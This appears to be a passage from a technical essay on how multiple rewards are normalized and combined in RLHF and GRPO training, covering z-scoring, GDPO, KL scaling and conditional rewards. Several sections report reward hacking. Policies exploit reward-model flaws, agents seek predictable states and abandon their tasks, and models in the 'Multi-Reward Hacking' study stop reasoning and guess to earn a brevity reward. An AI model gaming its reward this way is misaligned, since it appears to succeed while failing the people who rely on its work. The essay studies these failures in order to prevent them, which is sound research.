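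Even a precisely estimated mean and standard deviation can be the wrong ones to normalize with. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) gave each segment of a response its own reward and at first z-scored these rewards with one global mean and standard deviation. Early segments tend to have lower raw scores, so their z-scores were strongly negative instead of centring on 0, and the resulting language model performed poorly.

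### Fixed statistics are weights under another name

Substituting z-scores into the weighted sum gives

$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - m_k}{s_k} \;=\; \sum_k \frac{w_k}{s_k}\,r_k \;-\; \sum_k \frac{w_k m_k}{s_k}$$

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy or GRPO's advantages. The rest is a weighted sum of raw scores, with weights $w_k/s_k$ instead of $w_k$. If the standard deviations are 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, weighting both z-scores by 0.5 is equivalent to weighting raw helpfulness by 0.125 and raw harmlessness by 0.5, the same 1 to 4 ratio as raw-score weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

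Conversely, any raw weights $v_k$ are equivalent to weights $v_k s_k$ on the z-scores, so z-scoring with fixed statistics doesn't change which objectives a developer can write. In practice, it makes equal weights a reasonable first guess and keeps the meaning of a weight roughly the same after someone retrains a reward model. A developer who tries many weights and keeps the best could find the same objective without z-scoring.

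The weights are easy to interpret only if every term has a known spread. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) z-scores two bonus rewards over each batch, multiplies each by 0.1 and adds them to a main reward that it does not z-score. The two bonuses are comparable with each other, but the importance of a typical 0.1-point bonus depends on how much the main reward varies.

Subtracting a constant does matter when a procedure mixes scores with fixed numbers. *The N+ Implementation Details* replaces the reward model's score with −1 when a summary lacks an end-of-text marker. This penalizes the summary only if ordinary summaries score above −1. In one of the paper's examples, the human-written summary scored −1.7 and the supervised model's summary scored −3.4, so an unfinished summary would have received a higher reward than either.

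The constant must also be added only once per response. PPO code often assigns rewards token by token, and a constant added for every token favors or penalizes longer responses. The whitening function in OpenAI's 2019 code can add such a constant, because one setting divides the rewards by their standard deviation and then adds the original mean back. When *The N+ Implementation Details* used this setting, the summaries became shorter and won fewer comparisons, though they did about as well as the others at equal length. The per-token constant may explain this, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

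### Freezing or updating the statistics

The equivalence with reweighting holds as long as $s_k$ stays fixed. If the code keeps re-estimating $s_k$, the weights on the raw scores change during training. Suppose the same two rewards are uncorrelated and their z-scores have equal weights. The policy soon learns to avoid most harmful answers, so the standard deviation of harmlessness falls from 1 to 0.25 while that of helpfulness stays at 4.

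| | Start of training | Later, frozen statistics | Later, updated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor for harmlessness | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness points that offset one harmlessness point | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Harmlessness's share of the variance | 50% | 6% | 50% |

Freezing the statistics preserves the exchange rate between the rewards, but harmlessness gradually loses influence. Updating them keeps the rewards' influence equal, but each raw point of harmlessness then counts four times as much, even though the weights haven't changed.

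The case for updating is strongest when the reward itself changes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) rewards a game-playing agent for reaching situations that a neural network predicts badly. The scale of these prediction errors varies between games and over time, so the method divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a related method, computes its estimate from moving averages of the rewards and their squares:

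$$\bar r \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar r + (1-\alpha)\,\bar r_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \overline{r^2} \leftarrow \alpha\,\overline{r^2} + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{r^2}_{\text{batch}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\overline{r^2} - \bar r^{\,2}}$$

It uses $\alpha = 0.99$ and corrects for starting both averages at zero. At this $\alpha$, a batch's influence on the averages halves after 69 more batches.

Other projects recompute the statistics for every batch, which *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes as a way to reduce gradient variance. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which normalizes advantages over the batch, argues that the mean and standard deviation settle to constants when a batch has 1,024 or more samples. Large batches remove most of the sampling noise, but they can't prevent the drift shown in the table, which comes from a real change in the responses.

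A trained reward model usually stays the same throughout a run, so there is less reason to update its divisor. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, fixes the statistics before training so that the mapping from behaviour to reward never changes. Once the policy rarely gives harmful answers, much of the remaining variation in harmlessness scores may be error, which an updated divisor would amplify as it shrank. A frozen divisor avoids this, but it doesn't stop a reward from dominating if its spread grows. For most RLHF runs, freezing the statistics and logging the current standard deviations seems the better default. The developer can then choose when to recompute the statistics, knowing that this changes the weights.

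### The overall scale and the KL penalty

Z-scoring also changes the size of the combined reward, which changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. In the example, the combined reward has a standard deviation of 2.06 with equal weights on the raw scores and 0.71 with equal weights on the z-scores. At $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by about 62 with raw scores and 4 with z-scores. The policy trained on z-scores would therefore stay much closer to the starting model, and a developer comparing the two runs might attribute an effect of the stronger penalty to the new balance between the reward models. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.17 restores the penalty's original relative strength.

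Including more rewards has a similar effect. If $K$ uncorrelated z-scores each have weight $1/K$, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K}$, so going from one reward to four halves the standard deviation. Dividing the combined reward by its own standard deviation on the reference set corrects for both effects.

Some algorithms are less sensitive to the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by the same factor doesn't change GRPO's advantages or a KL penalty that the code adds as a separate loss. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, because runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds could end up at quite different distances from the starting model. Their controller changes $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, so it would need about 35 updates to compensate for a halved reward.

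### Outliers

The standard deviation squares every deviation, so a few extreme scores can dominate it. Lambert describes how such scores can arise when a model's answers regularly break off at the length limit, because the reward model then has to score text unlike its training data and its scores become unpredictable. If 99% of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% equal −20, the overall standard deviation is 2.2. Z-scoring would then more than halve the reward's weight among ordinary responses.

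The median absolute deviation resists such outliers. It is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed scores. In the example it stays close to 1. It fails when a reward gives more than half of the responses the same score, because it is then zero.

A robust divisor still leaves the outliers at about −20, so they can dominate an update. Outliers may also appear only after training has begun. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that reward scores drifted from their original distribution during PPO training and developed long tails. Dividing by a running standard deviation had little effect, but clipping the z-scores to a fixed range made training more stable.

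### Centring scores while training the reward model

Some developers fix the zero earlier, with an extra penalty in the reward model's own loss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2\big]$$

For a given score gap $\Delta$, the penalty is smallest when the scores are $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$. This removes the arbitrary offset for each prompt, which was necessary because the paper combined reward models by taking their minimum or median. The penalty can be zero at any gap, so it does not set the unit. The training library TRL offers a centring penalty through its `center_rewards_coefficient` setting, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

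*BaseReward* (2025) tried the pairwise penalty on a 7-billion-parameter reward model for images and text. Accuracy generally fell as the penalty's coefficient rose from 0 to 0.1, so the final model omits it. The penalty may have hurt accuracy because it pushes the two scores in a pair to opposite sides of zero, even when both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a looser version, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. It penalizes only the squared mean of all the scores in a batch of $B$ pairs:

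$$\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,c}) + r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big]\right)^2$$

The method was tested on an 8-billion-parameter reward model using RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs give the worse response the more attractive style. With a coefficient of 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy was nearly unchanged, going from 70.1% to 70.0%.

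Hong and colleagues then trained a small language model against a reward model regularized with a coefficient of 0.001. Its responses were 39% shorter than those of a model trained against an ordinary reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 9.02%, compared with 8.41%. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores has no effect. The regularization must therefore have changed the relative scores of responses to the same prompt.

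Why it did so is unclear. Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains extreme scores because its gradient is proportional to each score. But differentiating the formula gives a gradient proportional to the batch mean, which is the same for every response in the batch.

### Llama 2 chose first and normalized afterwards

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, which it released in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It did not add their scores. A rule chose one of them for each response:

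$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ are raw scores passed through the logistic function, so they lie between 0 and 1. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. Meta then used the logit function to turn these values back into raw scores, "whitened" them and subtracted the KL penalty. It considered whitening important for stability and for balancing the scores properly with the penalty.

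Whitening at this stage sets the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, but it cannot correct a mismatch between the reward models because it applies the same mean and standard deviation to both. If typical score gaps are 1 point for safety and 4 for helpfulness, dividing both by the same number leaves the helpfulness gaps four times as large. The KL penalty then restrains training more on safety prompts than on ordinary ones.

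The mismatch can also reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is untagged and one response has a safety score of 0.14. The rule keeps that score, whose logit is −1.8. The other response is safe but unhelpful, with a helpfulness score of 0.10 and a logit of −2.2. The unsafe response ranks higher, and applying the same shift and positive rescaling to both logits cannot change that order.

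Z-scoring each reward model separately before combining their scores could change which response ranks higher. If raw safety scores had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, an unsafe response with a raw safety score of −1.8 would have a z-score of −3.8. If raw helpfulness scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, a safe response with a raw helpfulness score of −2 would have a z-score of −0.5, so it would now rank above the unsafe one. The means matter as well as the standard deviations because the rule compares one model's score with the other's.

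### The case for leaving raw scores alone

The gap between two raw scores indicates how strong a preference is. If two responses differ by 0.3 in harmlessness, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators would pick the safer one only 57% of the time. If the scores also have a standard deviation of 0.3, z-scoring stretches the gap to 1 and so treats this near-tie like a raw gap of 1, for which the model predicts 73%.

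*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) argues against dividing by each group's standard deviation for a similar reason: it makes rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 look the same as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The paper instead subtracts the group mean and multiplies by a fixed factor of 6. Normalizing with fixed dataset statistics also preserves the difference in spread between those two groups, so it changes the balance between rewards without erasing how much each reward varies from prompt to prompt.

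The argument for raw scores assumes that they are logits of annotator agreement. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, found that scores kept moving apart during training without regularization. The summarization reward models in *The N+ Implementation Details* were also imperfectly calibrated, meaning that their score gaps did not match the observed rates of agreement. The loss used to train Llama 2's reward models further distorted their scores by requiring a larger gap when annotators reported a stronger preference.

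To turn the scores into calibrated logits, a developer can collect held-out comparisons for each reward model, find the $T$ for which $\sigma(\Delta/T)$ best predicts the annotators' choices, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' scores, and divide the scores by $T$. This keeps the information about strength of preference and removes much of the dependence on training settings. But dividing by a fixed $T$ also sets each reward model's weight in the combined reward. It gives more influence to reward models whose annotators chose more consistently, and consistency is a poor guide to how important an objective is.

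## Normalizing within each prompt

GRPO normalizes by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a weighted sum of rewards, subtracting the mean removes each prompt's arbitrary zero without changing the objective. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective, and if each reward has its own divisor, it changes the balance between the rewards on every prompt.

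### Subtracting the mean

A per-prompt baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the response being scored. The group mean breaks this condition slightly, because each response is part of its own mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the consequence is harmless:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

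Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $\bar r$ is their mean score and $b_i$ is the mean score of the other $G-1$ responses. If the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first response is 1.5 above the group mean, which is three quarters of its distance of 2 above the mean of the others. Subtracting $b_i$ gives an unbiased gradient because $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives an expected gradient that points in the right direction but is $1 - 1/G$ times as long, a factor that *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives for right-or-wrong rewards. The factor is 0.5 for groups of two and 0.94 for groups of sixteen. Because it is the same for every prompt and every reward, a higher learning rate makes up for it.

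Centring each reward before adding them gives the same advantages as centring only the total, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If each reward has its own divisor, the advantage of response $i$ to prompt $x$ is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}\,\big(r_k(x,y_i) - \bar r_k(x)\big)$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. The weight on the raw score is $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$. Unlike the weights that result from fixed dataset statistics, these differ from prompt to prompt and move as the policy changes, so training no longer maximizes any fixed weighted sum of the raw scores.

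With a single reward, the effect is milder. Dividing by a positive number changes how much each prompt counts, but not which of two responses to a prompt is better. Bay and Yearick explain that for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives nearly the same function. The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so one percentage point of success counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

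With several rewards, dividing each by its standard deviation also changes how many points of one reward offset a point of another. Suppose a user asks how to caramelize onions. Every sampled answer is equally harmless, so the harmlessness scores differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2. If both rewards are weighted 0.5 after the division, the weights on the raw scores are 0.25 for helpfulness and 25 for harmlessness, so one point of harmlessness offsets 100 points of helpfulness.

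Suppose answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B on helpfulness and 0.03 points lower on harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 88% of annotators would call A more helpful, and 50.7% would call B more harmless. After the within-prompt division, A leads by 1 on helpfulness and B leads by 1.5 on harmlessness, so training favours B. With fixed divisors of 2 and 1, A would lead by 1 on helpfulness and B by 0.03 on harmlessness.

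### Noise at full strength

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem with a simple model. Each score is a true utility $f_i$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, so the variance within a group is about

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Dividing by the standard deviation brings the total variance to 1, whatever the mixture of signal and noise. On the onion question, $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is zero for harmlessness, so the normalized scores are pure noise with the same spread as a meaningful reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result: for a given amount of noise, the mean squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. Halving the standard deviation of those rewards quadruples the bound.

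Random noise mostly slows training, because the updates it causes point in different directions and partly cancel. Systematic error is worse because its effects add up. If the harmlessness model scores any answer with a safety warning 0.03 higher, the division turns that small bias into consistent, full-strength pressure to put warnings in recipes. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" in image generation, where reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images, and says it leads policies to exploit flaws in the reward model.

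*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. Leaving out the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6% and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems, where a checker gives exact scores of 0 or 1. These runs did not add several rewards together, so they are evidence about noise but not about the balance between objectives.

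Normalizing the sum of the rewards doesn't prevent the problem when only a small reward varies. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks. An agent received 10 points for completing its task and a small reward, with a coefficient $\lambda$, for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is constant. If the prediction reward $s_i$ supplies nearly all of the remaining variation, the coefficient cancels:

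$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of similar size, and all three agents ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. In runs that failed this way, agents learned to reach highly predictable situations and stopped completing tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents without the prediction reward. The division was therefore a cause of the collapse, at least in this setting, where failed groups were common.

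Because of the same cancellation, the weights have to multiply the normalized scores. If the code multiplies a raw score by its weight and then normalizes that reward on its own, the weight cancels out in every group.

### Small constants, floors and silent groups

Most implementations divide by $\sigma_k(x) + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default in Wang's framework was $10^{-6}$, which changes the divisor on the onion question from 0.02 to 0.020001, too little to reduce the noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on $\epsilon$ to stabilize rewards that are nearly constant within a group. This doesn't work for scores that differ slightly, but it does work for the paper's example, a format reward that is 1 for every response, because the centred scores are then exactly zero.

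A much larger constant does help. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the harmlessness deviations on the onion question shrink to 9% of their fully normalized size, while those of a reward with a standard deviation of 2 keep 91%. The constant is in the reward's units, so each reward needs a different one, for example a fifth of its typical within-prompt standard deviation. As $\epsilon$ grows, $w_k/(\sigma_k(x)+\epsilon)$ approaches the same value on every prompt, so increasing $\epsilon$ gradually replaces per-prompt scaling with a fixed divisor.

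Another option is to set a minimum spread by dividing by the larger of $\sigma_k(x)$ and a floor $c_k$. This fully normalizes groups whose standard deviation is above the floor and limits how much the scores in other groups get stretched. A cruder method is to ignore a reward on prompts where its standard deviation falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.19 contributes nothing, while one with 0.21 contributes at full strength. To choose a floor, a developer could score several paraphrases of the same response, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary when the meaning stays the same.

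A reward that is the same for every response in a group contributes nothing, with or without the division. For a right-or-wrong reward, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, that is 0.8% at a success rate of one half but 66% at a success rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would contribute nothing on Big-Math. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples others in their place. This filter saves computation on right-or-wrong tasks, but it would not remove the onion question, because a reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed only partly solved the problem for Wang's agents.

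### Adding first or normalizing first

Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total, which gives

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_S(x)} \sum_k w_k\,\big(r_k(x,y_i) - \bar r_k(x)\big)$$

Dividing all the rewards by the standard deviation $\sigma_S(x)$ of the sum preserves both the developer's exchange rate between them and any mismatch in their scales. Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), a method from researchers at NVIDIA, instead normalizes each reward separately before weighting and adding them, much like the MO-GRPO method of Ichihara and colleagues.

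*GDPO* motivates the change with the smallest possible case, two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward, the second may earn one, for totals of (0, 1), or both, for totals of (0, 2). Earning both should arguably produce a stronger update, but GRPO produces the same update either way because the standard deviation of the totals doubles along with the difference between them. When the standard deviation is computed with $G-1$ in the denominator, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. Under GDPO, each reward that differs contributes ±0.71, so (0, 2) gives −1.41 and 1.41.

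| Rewards earned by the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO before its final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither; one | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| Neither; both | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| One; both | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| One; the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the division separates the two cases just as well. *GDPO* counters that, with more responses or more rewards, its method produces many more distinct advantages than GRPO without the division. But this is weak evidence, since noise creates distinct values too. *GDPO* also claims that its method recovers a signal in an example where two rewards always add up to 1, one going to the first two of three responses and the other to the third. But with equal weights, the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and add up to zero, so no signal is recovered.

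*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards. It proves that under GRPO, if the other responses in the group stay the same, a response's advantage depends only on the total of its rewards. The paper treats this as lost information, but it is also the purpose of a weighted sum. If the weights express the trade-off the developer wants, two responses with the same total are equally good, and an algorithm that treats them differently is using some other trade-off.

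Continuous scores can also lose information under GDPO. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when GRPO has only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. GDPO does this to every reward separately. If A and B were the only two answers to the onion question, A would get 0.71 for being much more helpful and −0.71 for scoring 0.03 lower on harmlessness. The two answers would tie, whereas GRPO on the raw sum would favour A.

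A developer who wants comparable scales and a stable trade-off between rewards can divide each reward by a fixed within-prompt standard deviation, add the results, and let GRPO normalize the total. The total could still be mostly noise on some prompts, but noise in a reward that barely varies could no longer outweigh a clear difference in another.

### GDPO's final step

After adding the normalized rewards, GDPO subtracts the batch mean from the sums and divides by their batch standard deviation. The subtraction changes nothing, because the sums already average zero within every group. The division scales every response's sum by the same factor, so (0, 2) still produces an update twice as strong as (0, 1).

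The division keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. Without it, the sum of four uncorrelated normalized rewards would have a standard deviation of 2. In *GDPO*'s experiments, runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. The division can also enlarge some advantages. If all the advantages are zero in half the groups in a batch, this halves the variance over the batch, and the advantages in the remaining groups grow by a factor of 1.41.

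### Tool calling

*GDPO*'s first experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. A format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward between −3 and 3 measured how closely the tool names and parameters matched the correct ones. The models trained for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

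| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

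GDPO beat GRPO by 2.6 and 1.7 points of accuracy. Without the division, the model's correctness reward in training rose as high as with GDPO, but the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. *GDPO* attributes this to instability. The difference in range, six points for correctness against one for format, probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards and reached 76%. Unlike the version without the division, ordinary GRPO enlarges the advantages in groups whose totals vary little. If all four tool calls are equally wrong and only the format differs, the format reward gets a full-size update. The same mechanism ruined Wang's agents, but here it would have helped, because the small reward was reliable and worth learning. The experiment did not test this explanation, or a version with the two rewards rescaled to the same range.

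### Mathematics with a length limit

The second experiment rewarded correct answers to competition problems and, separately, responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1. Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, they scored as follows:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
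| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more responses within the limit, but both methods made all three models less accurate on AIME. The 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 2 or 3 points is less than one problem. Over all five test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8% with GDPO and 68.3% with GRPO. The smallest model did better with GDPO than with GRPO on every test set.

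In the smallest model's training curves, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell. GDPO's correctness then recovered, but GRPO's declined again after about 400 steps. The arcsine formula may explain why GDPO pushed violations so low. For two right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GDPO maximizes a weighted sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$. With equal weights, on a prompt where 98% of responses meet the limit and 50% are correct, one more percentage point of compliance counts 3.6 times as much as one more percentage point of correctness.

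### Results from other studies

Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images, with rewards for accurate statements, coverage of a reference caption and good writing. With GDPO's per-reward normalization, the model's score on a test of correctness and completeness rose from 43.3 before training to 52.0. When they added the rewards before normalizing, it fell to 38.0. They didn't test fixed divisors, so the result doesn't show whether the order of operations or a mismatch of scale was responsible.

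*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine a Bradley-Terry preference model with a 0-or-1 checklist of whether an image matched its description. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO improved both. This setup is closer to ordinary RLHF than one that uses a format check, since one of the rewards was a learned preference model.

### Lowering the weight of the easy reward

A developer who cares more about correctness than length would lower the weight of the length reward. *GDPO* tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight of the correctness reward at 1. It also tested a conditional length reward, which rewards a short response only if the answer is correct. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the five test sets, then the share of responses over the length limit.

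| Length weight | GRPO, ordinary | GDPO, ordinary | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3%, 0.9% | 68.8%, 0.2% | 68.3%, 10.7% | 70.4%, 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8%, 1.0% | 68.7%, 0.5% | 70.0%, 14.6% | 70.4%, 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7%, 0.9% | 68.6%, 0.5% | 70.4%, 17.1% | 70.8%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8%, 2.1% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 70.6%, 20.2% | 71.2%, 13.8% |

With the ordinary reward, halving the length reward's weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit under either method. The model began to exceed it noticeably more often only at a weight of 0.25. This is probably because a weight matters most when two rewards favor different responses. When all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, or all are right, only the length reward can favor one over another, so lowering its weight changes at most how fast the responses get shorter. Under GRPO it doesn't change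 even that, because the weight cancels out when only one reward varies.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher version of the conflict in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They rewarded models for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping responses under 200 tokens, which is too short for many of the models' usual solutions. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

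| Training | Solved in four attempts | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.6% | 497 |
| correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| GRPO, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| brevity paid only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 |

The models trained on both rewards stopped reasoning and started guessing. With equal weights, the objective favors guessing, because a short guess earns one point for certain, while a long attempt earns one point only if it succeeds. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with three possible actions, that GRPO's average updates converge on the easier reward from any starting point. Putting the two rewards on a common scale does not help, because they already had the same range and the problem was that one was easier to earn.

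A weight of 0.1 should have discouraged guessing on any problem that the model could often solve. But when every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO's division restores the brevity reward to full strength, and guessing can then spread to other problems. Low weights did help the larger model in a test with a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserved the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model still collapsed.

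### Paying the easy reward only when the hard one is met

The remedy in both studies is to make one reward conditional on another:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With 0-or-1 rewards, a wrong answer then gets 0 however short it is, a correct long answer gets 1 and a correct short answer gets 2. In *GDPO*'s experiment, the change raised the AIME accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. However, 12.3% of the model's responses exceeded the limit, compared with 0.2% without the change.

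Changing the weights also began to have the intended effect. Lowering the conditional reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.25 increased the share of overlong responses from 4.9% to 13.8% under GDPO and from 10.7% to 20.2% under GRPO. At a weight of 0.25, the two methods differed by only 0.6 points in average accuracy. The design of the reward mattered more than whether the rewards were normalized before or after they were added.

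*GDPO*'s last experiment combined the conditional length reward with a reward for passing tests on programming problems, and some runs added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With three, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong responses on all four. However, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO among ideas that failed and advises making rewards conditional on correctness when a model exploits their combination.

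A condition can also be about length instead of correctness. Ye and colleagues gave their writing reward only when a caption was between half and twice as long as the reference. When they set only an upper limit, at three times the reference length, the model wrote very short captions, apparently to avoid mistakes, and scored 39.4 for correctness and completeness. Adding a lower limit raised the score to 54.0, but the captions became very long and did worse in head-to-head comparisons.

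Reward models need more care than 0-or-1 checks. Each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero, so a threshold on raw scores doesn't mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. The reward given to a response that fails the condition matters too. If a safe but clumsy answer has a raw helpfulness score of −2 and an unsafe answer gets 0 for failing the harmlessness condition, the unsafe answer receives the higher helpfulness reward. To prevent this, the developer should first shift the helpfulness scores so that they are all positive, or give failed responses less than the lowest score a passing one could get. The method also assumes that one objective clearly comes first, because a strict condition can't let a little more helpfulness compensate for a little more risk.

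### The objection that this is still weighting

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object that GDPO still combines the rewards into one number before each update. They argue that it still weights the rewards implicitly, and that conflicting objectives still interfere with one another in the same gradient step. The formula for the advantage supports this view, since it weights the raw scores by $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a prompt, normalization makes the choice between them depend on how much the sampled scores happen to vary.

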